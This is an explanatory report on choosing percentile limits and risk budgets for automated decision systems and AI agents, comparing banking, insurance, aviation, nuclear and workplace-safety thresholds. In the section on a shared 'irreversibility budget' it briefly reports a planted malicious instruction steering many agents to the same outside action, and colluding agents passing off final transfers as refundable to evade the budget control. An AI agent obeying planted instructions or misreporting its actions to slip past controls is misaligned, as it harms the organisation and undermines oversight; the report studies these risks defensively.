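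The limit needs converting too, and there is no general formula for it. If the original system's months are independent, its 95th percentile of annual loss is $56m, made up of one month at $40m, one at $6m and ten at $1m. Multiplying the monthly percentile by twelve would give $72m. The annual percentile includes a $40m month, which the monthly percentile misses, because an event with a 1% chance in a month has an 11% chance in a year. A monthly limit can also miss steady losses. A system that lost $7.9m every month would never exceed an $8m monthly limit, but it would lose almost $95m a year.

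The unit that a percentile budget counts can be a decision, a customer session, an agent or the whole institution. *Pricing the Risk of Runtime Compression* (2026), on compressing the data that a model stores while it handles requests, shows how much this choice matters. Its first design admitted a stream of 2,000 events, each with a 1 in 10,000 risk of failure, although the chance of at least one failure in the stream was 18%. The revised design limits the cumulative loss over the stream.

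The effect is larger for AI agents that deal with the public. Nagaraj and Lee note that at a million sessions a year, their tolerance of one irreversible catastrophe per thousand sessions would permit 1,000 catastrophes. In their simulation, human review alone reduced the rate to about 0.66 per thousand, or 660 a year at that volume. They conclude that a per-session tolerance is no real safeguard at this scale. An institution could instead set an annual tolerance, but limiting the chance of a catastrophe to 1% a year would require a rate of about 1 in 100 million sessions, far below what their simulation could measure.

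### The price of an exceedance

A budget also implies a price. Suppose system A earns $10m a month with a 5% chance of an exceedance, and system B earns $9m with a 1% chance. Under any tolerance from 1% up to but not including 5%, only B is acceptable. The bank gives up $1m a month to lower the chance of an exceedance by four percentage points, so it pays

$1m / 0.04 = $25m

for each exceedance it avoids. A bank that instead compared expected values, and counted each exceedance as a cost of v, would prefer B when $9m − 0.01v is greater than $10m − 0.05v, which means when v is above $25m. By adopting the rule, the bank acts as if avoiding one exceedance is worth at least that much. If the earnings figures are already net of losses, the $25m comes on top of the money that the bank loses in the exceedance itself.

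The price depends on the alternatives. If A earned $30m, the same rule would imply a price of at least $525m. A wider choice of systems can also give an upper bound. Suppose the tolerance is 3% and a third system, C, earns $9.8m with a 3% chance of an exceedance. The bank chooses C, giving up $0.2m compared with A to lower the chance of an exceedance by two percentage points, which implies a price of at least $10m. It declines to give up another $0.8m for the further two points that B would save, so the price is at most $40m. A board can compare this range with what it believes an exceedance costs. If a typical exceedance is a $9m loss that the bank absorbs without trouble, even $10m on top of the loss looks high, and the tolerance may be too strict.

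In constrained optimisation, the shadow price of a limit is the rate at which the best achievable result improves as the limit loosens. If the bank must choose either A or B, the best result jumps from $9m to $10m when the tolerance reaches 5% and is flat on either side, so the shadow price is zero almost everywhere. If the bank can instead choose randomly between A and B each month, a tolerance of 3% lets it use each half the time and earn $9.5m a month on average. Each extra percentage point of tolerance adds $250,000 a month, so the shadow price is $25m per exceedance, the same as before.

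Nagaraj and Lee calculate shadow prices for limits on AI agents, measured in the cost of the controls the institution needs. In a simplified version of their model, each unit of a control, such as human review, removes a fixed proportion of the remaining harm. Starting from a tail average of H, c units of control leave H·e^(−λc), where λ is the strength of the control. To reach a limit of B, the institution needs

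c = ln(H / B) / λ

units. If a unit costs κ, the shadow price of the limit is κ/(λB). It doubles whenever the limit halves, so loosening a strict limit slightly saves much more than loosening a lax one by the same amount.

In Nagaraj and Lee's numerical example, raising the limit on data exposure by one unit would save 0.48 units of cost, and raising the limit on compliance breaches would save 0.30. Raising the tolerance for catastrophe would save nothing, because the tail limit on financial loss already forces the institution to make about 99% of catastrophic actions impossible, whereas the catastrophe tolerance alone would require only 90%. A limit can therefore have a shadow price of zero because another limit is stricter, even if the institution values avoiding the harm. Nagaraj and Lee note that different parameters could reverse the result.

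The implied price is also the same for every exceedance, whatever its size. If A's exceedances were losses of $9m and B's were losses of $100m, the bank would be paying $1m a month for exceedances that are rarer but more than ten times as large. A limit on the tail average would account for size, and choosing it over a percentile limit can determine whether any design passes. In Nagaraj and Lee's session simulation, about half of the control settings were acceptable when the $2,500 limit on financial loss applied to the 99th percentile. When the same limit applied to the average of the worst 1%, adding more review and reversibility never brought that average low enough, because some irrevocable payments of around $80,000 always got through.

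### Dividing a budget among harms

An institution usually has one overall risk appetite but faces several kinds of harm. It can set a separate tolerance for breaking each limit, or use a joint constraint, which sets one tolerance for breaking any of them. A board is likely to ask how often anything will go wrong, which a joint constraint addresses directly, but *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) says joint constraints are harder to deal with. A joint constraint also lets a system use the whole allowance on one kind of harm, so a bank that accepts a 5% chance of breaking any limit could end up with a 5% chance of leaking customer data, which it might not accept.

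The union bound, or Boole's inequality, links the two forms. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. So if each harm stays within its own tolerance and the tolerances add up to 5%, the joint constraint at 5% holds, however the harms are related. Engineers use the term "risk allocation" for dividing a total tolerance this way. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) splits a controller's total allowance among its constraints by this method.

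The risk allowance need not be divided equally. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) compares it to a scarce resource that a planner should divide to minimise cost. Suppose an extra percentage point of tolerance for credit losses would let the bank earn $250,000 more a month, while an extra point for data exposure would save $50,000 a month in security costs. The bank gains $200,000 a month by moving a point from data exposure to credit losses, and it can keep moving points until an extra one is worth the same for either risk. This method treats a leak of customer data as no worse than a credit loss above its limit, so a bank that disagrees should fix its tolerance for leaks first and optimise the rest.

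The union bound is also conservative, because it counts overlapping events more than once. Suppose the bank allows 3% for credit losses and 1% each for data exposure and compliance breaches, for a total of 5%. If every data leak is a compliance breach and there are no other compliance breaches, the true chance of breaking any limit is at most 4%, so at least one percentage point of the bank's risk appetite goes unused. *Efficient Relaxations for Joint Chance Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2016), on voltage limits in electricity grids, tightens the bound by subtracting the overlap. But when the overlap is unknown and has to be bounded from the separate probabilities, the improvement usually vanishes for small tolerances, which institutions tend to want.

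*CENTRY* (2026), a framework for estimating AI risk continuously, splits the total by component instead, into budgets for data, hardware and models. Each team can then see how much of its budget is left. This works less well when a loss occurs only if two components fail together, such as a mislabelled dataset and an overconfident model, because any division of the blame is then arbitrary.

deVadoss proposes a similar division for a different quantity, the chance of wrongly certifying an AI deployment that fails too often. A regulator fixes this chance for a whole firm, and the firm may split it among its deployments in any proportions. A firm then cannot gain a fresh allowance by breaking one deployment into several, provided that the regulator knows which deployments belong to it. This budget covers mistakes in testing and does not permit any additional exceedances in use.

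### Harms that may not be traded

An acceptance set is the collection of outcome distributions that an institution is willing to accept. Nagaraj and Lee call this set the institution's risk-appetite statement and assign each part of it to a named function within the institution.

| Part of the acceptance set | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Limit on financial loss | Treasury or finance |
| Limit on data exposure | Chief information security officer or privacy office |
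| Limit on compliance breaches | Compliance |
| Whether more of one harm may be traded for less of another | Enterprise risk committee or board |
| Hard limit on irreversible catastrophe | Board, legal department or regulator |

The fourth row is the least familiar. A security officer can say how much data exposure is too much, but has no authority to accept more of it in return for lower credit losses. Some institutions avoid the question by converting every harm into dollars at a fixed rate and limiting the total. Nagaraj and Lee object that this "hides a value judgement inside a constant". The Financial Stability Board divides the work in a compatible way, with the board of directors approving the appetite statement and the chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer turning it into limits for the business lines.

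Nagaraj and Lee give catastrophe its own row so that profits cannot offset it. If an institution only attaches a large penalty to catastrophes, a sufficiently profitable system can always outweigh the penalty. A hard limit prevents this, but setting the limit still involves a trade-off. An institution that tolerates one catastrophe in a thousand sessions, rather than one in ten thousand, has presumably weighed what it would give up to meet the stricter limit.

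Nagaraj and Lee propose making the catastrophic action impossible, for example by giving the agent no permission to send irrevocable payments. They also show how to tell in advance when no other measure will keep the system within its limit. In their example, up to 0.59% of sessions involve a catastrophe costing at least $50,000. These make up 59% of the worst 1% of sessions, so the tail average over that 1% is at least about $30,000, twelve times the $2,500 limit. The proof assumes that human reviewers cannot stop a catastrophic action. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if reviewers can stop some of them, review can partly replace prevention. The drawback of prevention is that customers with a legitimate need for an irrevocable payment have to get it some other way.

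Small losses do not make a prohibited use acceptable, so an organisation should not set a budget for one. *CENTRY* requires an organisation to check that the law permits the intended use before it sets any budget.

### One budget for many agents

Dividing a budget in advance is difficult when dozens of agents act at once and nobody knows which of them will need it. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose a shared account, the "irreversibility budget". The ledger in their purchasing simulation is a simple version of this account. In the full design, software outside the agents' control checks the allowances of each agent, its workflow and the whole organisation, and blocks any action that would overdraw one of them.

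The simulation also shows why separate limits are not enough. In one setup, each of the 50 agents had only its own cap of $50,000 per purchase and a limit on how often it could buy. Every purchase was permitted, but the fleet exceeded the organisation's $250,000 limit in all 300 runs, with losses averaging 2.4 times that limit. A fleet of ten agents stayed within the limit, while a fleet of a thousand reached 48 times the limit, because the individual caps stayed the same as the fleet grew.

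The shared account kept losses near 48% of the limit at every fleet size. That leaves about half of the risk appetite unused, because the average loss on a purchase is less than half of what the account charges for it. But when Mohammadi and Bindschaedler doubled the account, losses exceeded the organisation's limit in up to 33% of runs. They warn that an organisation cannot set the account's size directly from its tolerance for actual losses.

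The account also has to ration what agents can draw from it. In the simulation, a price alert led all the agents to try to buy at once, and the account allowed only 14% of these purchases. Ordinary purchases afterwards had to wait until the account was replenished. In another test, one runaway workflow used up so much of a shared account that a normal one completed only 48% of its work. Adding a separate allowance of 60% of the total within the shared account raised this to 89%.

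People can still approve purchases once the account is empty, but the software charges these purchases to a separate, audited allocation and leaves the ordinary limit unchanged. In one test, allowing up to 50 such approvals per period brought purchasing back up to 93% after the burst and added $75,000 of exposure. The organisation can then distinguish extra risk someone chose to take from risk its controls missed.

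All of this depends on correct charges. Losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs when the account charged half the proper amount, and in 77% when colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable. The simulation also assumes that a common trigger makes many agents act alike. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler support this assumption with records from a public security benchmark, in which a single malicious instruction planted in shared material led to the same outside action in 84% of runs on average. These records do not measure how large the losses would be in a real organisation.

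### Whose appetite counts?

So far the bank has been deciding how much of its own money to risk, but many of the harms an automated decision system can do fall on other people. Suppose the exceedances of systems A and B are months in which the bank wrongly freezes a large number of customers' accounts and pays no compensation. If the bank chooses A, it gains $1m a month, and the chance that its customers face such a month rises by four percentage points. Calling this the bank's risk appetite is odd, since the customers never agreed to the risk and may not know about it.

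One form of the objection is based on rights. If people have a right not to suffer serious harm from others without their consent, the bank cannot justify the harm by its own profits or the convenience of other customers. This right is hard to apply to risk. If every small risk of harm violates it, the bank cannot hold accounts at all, because human staff also freeze some of them by mistake. If only actual harm violates it, the bank may owe compensation afterwards, but it cannot use the right to choose a tolerance beforehand. A defender of rights therefore has to argue separately for some threshold of acceptable risk, or for a condition such as a fair share in the benefits.

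Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, ask whether anyone affected could reasonably reject the principle behind a decision. They compare individuals' complaints rather than adding them up. Suppose an exceedance costs customers $10m in total, either as $10 for each of a million people or as $1m for each of ten small businesses, which then fail. In the second case, each business owner has a far stronger complaint against A than any shareholder has against the slightly lower profits under B.

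Contractualists disagree about whether to judge the complaint by the harm an unlucky person suffers or by the risk each person faced in advance. If the ten businesses are effectively a random draw from a million customers, choosing A adds a risk of about 1 in 2.5 million per month for each customer, which is hard to complain about. If the same ten businesses would suffer every time, their added risk is 4% a month, yet the percentile of total loss is the same in both cases.

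The cost-benefit reply is that the institution should count harm to others in full, setting its tolerance so that the implied price of an exceedance matches the harm it does to everyone. If an exceedance costs customers $60m, choosing B saves them $2.4m in an average month, which is more than the $1m it costs the bank, so B is better. If an exceedance costs them $10m, B saves them only $0.4m, so A is better. The two are equally good at $25m, the implied price from before. Refusing every risk that people have not agreed to would also deprive them of benefits such as quicker loans or fewer frauds.

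The weak point of this reply is compensation. In the $10m case, the bank could pay its customers $0.4m in an average month and still be $0.6m better off. Economists call such a change a Kaldor–Hicks improvement, even if the bank pays nothing. Customers who lose money have little reason to accept that calculation if the bank keeps the gain. Paying them in full would remove much of the objection for financial harm, but not for harm that money cannot repair.

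The Financial Stability Board's definitions partly support the objectors. Risk appetite must stay within risk capacity, which accounts for the institution's obligations, including conduct obligations, to depositors, customers and other stakeholders. Duties to customers are therefore an external limit on appetite, and a bank may not trade them for profit. The appetite statement must also take customers' interests into account, but the bank's own directors interpret those interests. Similarly, the regulator is the only outsider on Nagaraj and Lee's list of decision-makers, and it is listed only for the hard limit.

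A procedural reply is that people can challenge a stated number, whether or not it is right. An institution that accepts a system without stating a tolerance still imposes a risk, but nobody outside can tell how large it is. Balan and Zamil make a similar argument about banking supervisors, who cannot examine everything and so always tolerate some chance of missing a problem. They argue that teams may apply an unstated tolerance unevenly and let it drift, while a written one records the reasons for a decision and makes it easier to hold the people who set it to account. They suggest that supervisors could publish parts of the written tolerance.

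Balan and Zamil's limited evidence comes mainly from published documents and interviews at two authorities, both of which rely more on qualitative statements than on numerical thresholds. They find little public information about how either framework works in practice. A third authority, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, introduced a risk appetite statement in 2016 but, according to its senior supervisors, no longer uses it to guide internal governance.

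Stating a number also helps only if the institution cannot quietly change it to suit the system it prefers. *Structured Stochastic Representations of Integrated Dynamic Strategies* requires an institution to choose its thresholds by an auditable rule before it compares any policies. The people at risk must also be able to see the number, and someone with the power to change it must be obliged to answer them. Even then, people who can object to a risk have not necessarily agreed to it, so the procedural reply does not fully meet the rights-based objection. It still gives customers something definite to object to, particularly if the bank publishes the conversions along with the budget. A 46% chance of at least one month of mass account freezes in a year would probably alarm many more of them than "the 95th percentile of monthly loss" would.

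## Where have the percentiles and limits used in other fields come from?

Several fields with more experience have official figures that an institution might borrow when choosing a tolerance for an automated decision system, but those figures measure very different things.

| Field | Official figure | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Bank trading, 1996 rules | 99th percentile over ten days | Losses on trading positions |
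| Bank trading, newer rules | Average of the worst 2.5% | The same losses, in stressed markets |
| Insurance (EU) | 99.5th percentile over one year | Fall in an insurer's own funds |
| Airliners | One in a billion per flight hour | Each type of catastrophic system failure |
| Nuclear reactors (US) | 95% probability with 95% confidence | Fuel staying within a limit in a given event |
| Workplace and public safety (UK) | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million per year | One person's risk of death |

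### Banking: from the 99th percentile to a tail average

From the late 1990s, the Basel Committee, where bank supervisors agree international standards, let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses. A model had to estimate the 99th percentile of loss over ten days, and the bank had to hold at least three times that estimate. The rule fixed the percentile and the period, but the dollar limit moved with each bank's positions.

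The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) explains what went wrong with this rule in the 2008 financial crisis. The percentile gave banks an incentive to take on tail risk, as Basak and Shapiro's model had predicted. The rule also assumed that a bank could sell or hedge any position within ten days, but when markets became illiquid, banks had to hold many positions for much longer. Because the models relied on recent prices, banks entered the crisis with too little capital, and their capital requirements rose during it.

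The review proposed a tail average over the worst 2.5% of outcomes, with periods from ten days to a year depending on how long a bank would need to get out of a position. The Basel Committee (2016) adopted both. The Committee's *Minimum capital requirements for market risk*, which replaced the 2016 text in 2019, kept the tail average.

The review justified the figure of 97.5% by saying that it would capture a "broadly similar" level of risk to the old 99th percentile, with more stable results. For a normal distribution the match is almost exact. The 99th percentile is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. The tail average over the worst 2.5% is the height of the bell curve at the 97.5th percentile, divided by 2.5%:

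0.0584 / 0.025 = 2.34 standard deviations.

The two figures diverge when large losses are more common than in a normal distribution. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is a standard example of these fat tails, and the lending system described earlier is a more extreme one.

| Distribution of loss | 99th percentile | Tail average (worst 2.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.33 standard deviations | 2.34 standard deviations |
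| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 2.62 standard deviations | 2.91 standard deviations |
| Original lending system | $6m | $19.6m |

So the new rule requires about the same capital as the old one when losses are roughly normally distributed, and more when the tails are heavier.

The 2013 proposal also changed the conditions under which a bank measures its losses. The bank has to find the worst twelve months for its portfolio since at least 2005. Many of today's risk factors have no price history that long, so it does the search with a smaller set that does and then scales the result up. If the smaller set gives a tail average of $50m in the worst year and $20m now, and the full set gives $24m now, the bank uses

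$50m × ($24m / $20m) = $60m.

In this example the choice of year multiplies the requirement by 2.5, far more than any plausible change of percentile would.

Few banks yet calculate their capital this way. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), Canada and Japan have implemented the new standard, the EU has postponed it twice, to January 2027, and very few banks anywhere have adopted internal models under it. The law firm TLT gives January 2027 as the date for most of the UK's changes and January 2028 for internal models. The United States published a new proposal in March 2026, and the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise its rules at the start of December, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

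The Commission's June text would also let any EU bank whose requirement rises under the new rules apply a multiplier that offsets the increase until the end of 2029. Such a bank would calculate a tail average but hold roughly the capital that the old rules required. The measures depend on the European Parliament and the Council raising no objection (The Brussels Times, *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks*). The EU's longer-term rules were not settled either. Wilkes (2026), in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, reported on 3 December that the Commission would probably drop a planned rebate for the standardised approach, the method for banks that do not use their own models.

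### The backtest and its three zones

A bank allowed to use its own model has a reason to underestimate risk, so the 1996 rules came with a test, described in the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Each day the bank estimates the 99th percentile of the next day's loss. Over about 250 trading days, the supervisor counts the "exceptions", the days when the actual loss exceeded the estimate. The test uses one-day losses because a bank's positions change too much over ten days for a fair comparison.

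An accurate model should produce two or three exceptions a year. The Committee calculated how often models of different quality would produce other numbers of exceptions and divided the results into three zones. The last three columns below show how often a model falls in each zone, depending on the share of days its estimates actually cover.

| Zone | Exceptions | Capital multiplier | 99% covered | 98% covered | 97% covered |
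|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 3 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 3.4–3.85 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

A model that covers only 98% of days has twice as many exceptions as it should, yet lands in the green zone 44% of the time. The Committee concluded that no single cut-off would catch most bad models without failing many good ones. In the yellow zone, the supervisor therefore presumes that the multiplier should rise, but the bank can try to show that its model is sound. In the red zone, the increase is practically automatic.

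The size of the penalty also comes from a calculation. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage, and for a normal distribution the 99th percentile is about 1.14 times the 98th. Raising a multiplier of 3 by 14% adds about 0.4, which is the first increase in the yellow zone. The Committee acknowledged that fat tails could require larger increases.

The probabilities assume that each day's result is independent of the others. A sudden change in the market can break this assumption and produce many exceptions with a single cause. The Committee allowed supervisors to take that into account, but only in the most extraordinary circumstances. SAMA's *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, part of the Saudi central bank's rulebook, still uses the same three zones but calls the middle one amber.

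### Insurance: one year in 200

Solvency II, the EU's rulebook for insurers, sets a stricter percentile over a longer period. An insurer's required capital must equal the 99.5th percentile of the loss of its own funds over one year, according to *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement* in the online rulebook of EIOPA, the European insurance authority. *Solvency Risks*, a guide by the FMA, Austria's financial supervisor, describes this as the largest annual loss to expect once every 200 years on average. "Largest" is slightly misleading, since the loss in such a year can be much bigger than the percentile.

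An insurer that held exactly the required capital every year would have a 63% chance of at least one loss larger than that capital in 200 independent years, which is easy to miss if the 200 years are read as a long period of safety. Among 2,000 such insurers, an average of ten would have such a loss each year. These failures would probably cluster in certain years, because the same market crash would hit many insurers at once.

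The figure covers only risks that the insurer can quantify, and it is based on the assumption that the insurer will stay in business. A one-year period makes sense if the insurer can raise new capital or transfer its policies at the end of a bad year, which may be hard when other insurers have had a bad year too. Nobody has 200 years of comparable data, so insurers and regulators must extrapolate from shorter records.

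The standard method also has to combine different kinds of risk. EIOPA requires each risk module, such as market risk or health insurance risk, to meet the 99.5% standard by itself, and then applies correlation coefficients to get the total. If two modules need 100 each and the coefficient is 0.25, the insurer needs

√(100² + 100² + 2 × 0.25 × 100 × 100) = 158.

With a coefficient of 1 it would need 200. The formula is exact for jointly normal losses but can understate the total for lumpy ones, like the two loans earlier. The EU's 2025 revision of Solvency II, which member states must apply from 30 January 2027, keeps the 99.5% level.

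### Aviation: one in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators have published an unusually frank account of where their number comes from. A catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems, meaning one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill most people on board, must be "extremely improbable". Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency interprets this as a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour, averaged over a typical flight, and derives it in four steps:

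1. Historically, serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes happened about once per million flight hours.
2. Failures of the aircraft's systems caused about 10% of them, or one per ten million hours.
3. New designs should do no worse than this.
4. An aircraft is assumed to have about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so each may have a hundredth of the total, or one per billion hours.

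The guidance calls the figure of 100 arbitrary. Regulators needed a figure because without one, nobody could tell whether a single system was safe enough until engineers had analysed the whole aircraft. Using the figure is a form of the risk allocation described earlier, with the risk split into equal shares.

No manufacturer can test a probability this small directly, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of components. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion, a tenth of the target. But if 1% of one channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other, the chance of losing both in the same hour is about one in ten million, a hundred times the target.

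US and European rules therefore also prohibit any design in which a single failure can be catastrophic, however improbable that failure is. The US Federal Aviation Administration kept both this prohibition and the numerical limit when it revised its rule in 2024. For software, regulators require a more rigorous development process when a failure would do more harm. They don't ask for a failure probability for software errors, because there is no accepted way to estimate one.

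The target also applies only to failures that engineers have classified as catastrophic. On the Boeing 737 MAX, one faulty sensor could make the flight control software push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had put this failure in less severe categories, partly because it assumed pilots would respond within seconds. Two aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

### Nuclear engineering: the 95/95 criterion

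A fuel rod in a pressurised-water reactor can overheat if a film of steam forms around it and insulates it from the cooling water. In its review plan, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks designers to show, with 95% confidence, that the hottest rod has a 95% probability of avoiding this during normal operation and foreseeable disturbances. The 95% probability is the percentile, and the 95% confidence level allows for the limited number of tests or computer runs behind the estimate.

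The Commission applied the same percentile to accidents in which a reactor loses its coolant. Its 1988 rule required a "high level of probability" that the fuel's metal cladding would stay below limits such as 2,200°F, and in its 1989 guidance the Commission accepted 95% as high enough. The main reason it gave was consistency with standard practice, because its staff had long accepted 95% for the steam-film problem.

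The 5% chance of exceeding a safety limit in a nuclear reactor applies only if a given accident happens. If a reactor has such an accident once in 10,000 years, the cladding exceeds its temperature limit once in 200,000 years. The temperature limit also has its own margin. A bank that applied the same 95% standard to its monthly losses would have neither protection, and would exceed its limit about once every 20 months.

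### Public safety: the tolerable and the unacceptable

The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, uses two boundaries for a person's annual risk of death. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets the upper boundary, above which a risk is normally unacceptable, at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for the wider good of society. The HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable for both groups. Between the two boundaries, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as low as is reasonably practicable.

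The figure for workers goes back to the HSE's work on nuclear power stations in the 1980s and roughly matches the risk in the most dangerous ordinary occupations. Over a 40-year career, it adds up to a 3.9% chance of being killed at work. The HSE made the public's boundary ten times stricter as a matter of judgement. It justified the lower boundary by comparing it with the background risk of death from all causes, which averages about 1 in 100 per year over a lifetime.

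The HSE has acknowledged that the upper boundaries rarely matter in practice, since most British industries do far better. The duty to keep reducing the risk usually matters more. It requires an operator to take a further measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a measure halves an annual risk of death of 1 in 10,000 for 1,000 workers, which prevents one death every 20 years on average. At the HSE's 2001 value of about £1m for each death prevented, the benefit is £50,000 a year, and the operator may have to spend considerably more than that.

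Limits on individual risk also do not account for accidents that kill many people at once. The HSE therefore proposed a separate limit, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people should have a chance of less than 1 in 5,000 per year.

### Methods for choosing a threshold

Banks often base their internal capital targets on a credit rating. If about 0.03% of AA-rated companies default each year, a bank that wants an AA rating holds enough capital to survive 99.97% of years. A credit rating is a good basis for a threshold when the people relying on the institution understand ratings and can take their money elsewhere. However, the match between ratings and percentiles is only approximate. Actuaries often relate Solvency II's 99.5% to a BBB rating, but the historical default rate for BBB-rated companies is well under 0.5% a year.

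A percentile can also contain a hidden allowance for other problems. The Basel Committee's rules on bank lending use 99.9% over one year. In a 2005 note, the Committee said it chose this high level partly because banks' own estimates would contain errors. The figure therefore does not mean that the Committee expected banks to fail only once in 1,000 years.

Aviation based its target on the historical record, which shows that a target is achievable and that people have lived with the resulting risk, but not that they were right to accept it. A new technology has no such record, and existing records go out of date. Flying has become much safer since regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure, so repeating the derivation with today's accident rates would give a stricter target.

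The obvious benchmark for an automated decision system is the person or process it replaces. Around 1960, British regulators asked that automatic landing be about ten times safer than human pilots, who had a fatal accident about once in a million landings. Such a comparison can justify replacing the existing process if both face the same cases, but any flaws in that process carry over into the benchmark. Comparing averages can also mislead, because every copy of a model may make the same mistake on the same day, which a hundred loan officers are unlikely to do.

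Cost-benefit analysis compares what a stricter threshold would cost with what it would prevent. *Tractable bank capital structure* (Bayraktar, Chevalier and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bank under different rules and plots its value to shareholders against its probability of survival. For the parameters tried, a stricter capital requirement is often the way to make the bank safer at the lowest cost to shareholders. Such a curve shows how much shareholder value each level of safety costs, but somebody still has to choose the level. The model contains only one bank, so it omits the damage that one failure does to others.

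The costs may also fall unevenly. *Optimal collective investment under regulatory uncertainty* (Chen, Laudagé and Zhu, 2026) models a fund that must meet possible future wealth requirements with a stated average probability. Investors lose the most when that probability is high or the fund has little capital, and those with small stakes can bear a disproportionate share of the loss. Both papers are preprints with illustrative numbers.

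The remaining method is convention, and the nuclear 95% is the clearest example. A shared convention makes designs comparable and stops each applicant from arguing for a threshold that suits it. But convention is no reason to prefer 95% to 93% or 97%, and it is dangerous to reuse the number in a setting where the consequences are different.

### Did regulators choose the round numbers first?

Critics suspect that regulators often picked a round percentile and found the reasons afterwards. The best evidence comes from bank capital. The Basel Committee proposed its multiplier of three in 1995, as a general allowance for the weaknesses of banks' models. Two years later, Gerhard Stahl's article *Three Cheers* gave a mathematical argument for it. For any symmetric distribution, the chance of a loss more than k standard deviations above the mean is at most 1/(2k²). Setting this to 1% gives k =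 7.07, which is 3.03 times the 2.33 standard deviations that give the same chance under a normal distribution. A bank that wrongly assumes normal losses is therefore still covered at the 99th percentile if it triples its estimate, provided its losses are symmetric.

The move to 97.5% fits the same pattern, since the Committee chose the new level to roughly match what the old one required. The nuclear regulator also cited its own earlier practice.

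The one-in-a-billion target, by contrast, started from accident data, and its only arbitrary step is labelled as arbitrary. The boundaries of the backtesting zones follow from calculated error rates, although the 95% and 99.99% cut-offs behind them are conventions. A round number is also weak evidence that a limit is arbitrary. When the accident rate is known only to within a factor of two or three, a target of 1.3 in a billion would be more precise than the data justify.

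Regulators usually seem to have had reasons for the order of magnitude of a percentile or limit, but to have relied on convention for the exact figure. In banking, the exact percentile mattered less than the other settings used with it. If losses were normally distributed, moving from 99% to 99.5% would have raised a bank's required capital by 11%, whereas the multiplier raised it by 200%.

### What transfers to automated decisions

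The reasoning in these fields transfers better than the numbers. A bank can follow aviation's steps for its lending system by finding out how often human lending led to a serious loss, deciding whether the system has to match or beat that rate, and dividing the allowed rate among the ways the system could fail. It can also use zones instead of a single cut-off, so that an ambiguous result leads to an investigation.

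The first obstacle is usually a lack of loss data. A trading desk produces a new result every day, and its bank can test against decades of market prices. A lending system's bad loans may take years to appear, and its developers may have replaced the underlying model several times by then. There is hardly any public record of how large the losses from AI agents are.

The established thresholds are also set in a common unit, such as money or deaths. Market prices and mortality tables can't be used to work out how many wrongful refusals of a service equal one data leak, so an automated system needs a separate limit for each kind of harm. The institution has a historical or human benchmark for only some of these limits.

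Independence is the hardest condition to meet. An institution might use one AI model to check another and multiply their error rates, as engineers do with two channels on an aircraft. But if both models come from the same developer or learned from similar data, they may miss the same cases. The purchasing agents in Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation had this problem on a larger scale, because they all reacted to one trigger.

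The rules that aviation and the HSE use alongside their numbers are easier to adopt than the numbers themselves when there is too little data to estimate a small probability. An institution can require that no single error by a model or a person can cause an irreversible loss. It can also keep reducing the risk of a system that is already within its limits until the next measure would cost far more than it is worth.

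## How much testing shows that a percentile limit is met?

Once an institution has chosen a percentile and a limit, it has to judge from a finite number of scenarios whether a system meets them. This judgement involves two probabilities that are easy to confuse because both are often 5%. The tolerance, ε, is the share of scenarios in which the institution lets the system exceed its limit. The second probability, β, is the highest chance the institution will accept that a system passes the test when its true exceedance rate is above ε. The confidence level is 1 − β. Because ε describes the system's behaviour in use and β describes the risk of a misleading test, the institution can set them independently. A bank can combine a loose tolerance of 5% with a strict confidence level of 99.9%, or a strict tolerance with a lower confidence level.

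### Counting exceedances

In the simplest test, the testers draw n independent scenarios and pass the system only if it stays within the limit in all of them. A system whose true exceedance rate is exactly ε gets through one scenario with probability 1 − ε and through all n with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Worse systems get through less often. The test therefore has the required confidence level if

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ β, or equivalently n ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

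| Tolerance | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

For a small tolerance ε and 95% confidence, the number of clean runs needed, n, is about 3/ε. The same calculation is why nuclear engineers often use 59 computer runs for the 95/95 criterion. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more runs. For a monthly budget, 59 clean runs in live operation would take almost five years and 299 would take about 25, so testers usually have to simulate them.

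This test rejects many good systems. The original lending system loses more than $8m in only 1% of months, while the bank's budget of $8m at the 95th percentile allows 5%. The system's chance of 59 clean runs is 0.99⁵⁹, or about 55%, so the test rejects it about 45% of the time.

A longer test can allow some exceedances. deVadoss uses 400 runs, a threshold of 5% and a confidence level of 97.5%, which together allow up to 11 exceedances. The table gives the chance of passing each test for systems with different true exceedance rates.

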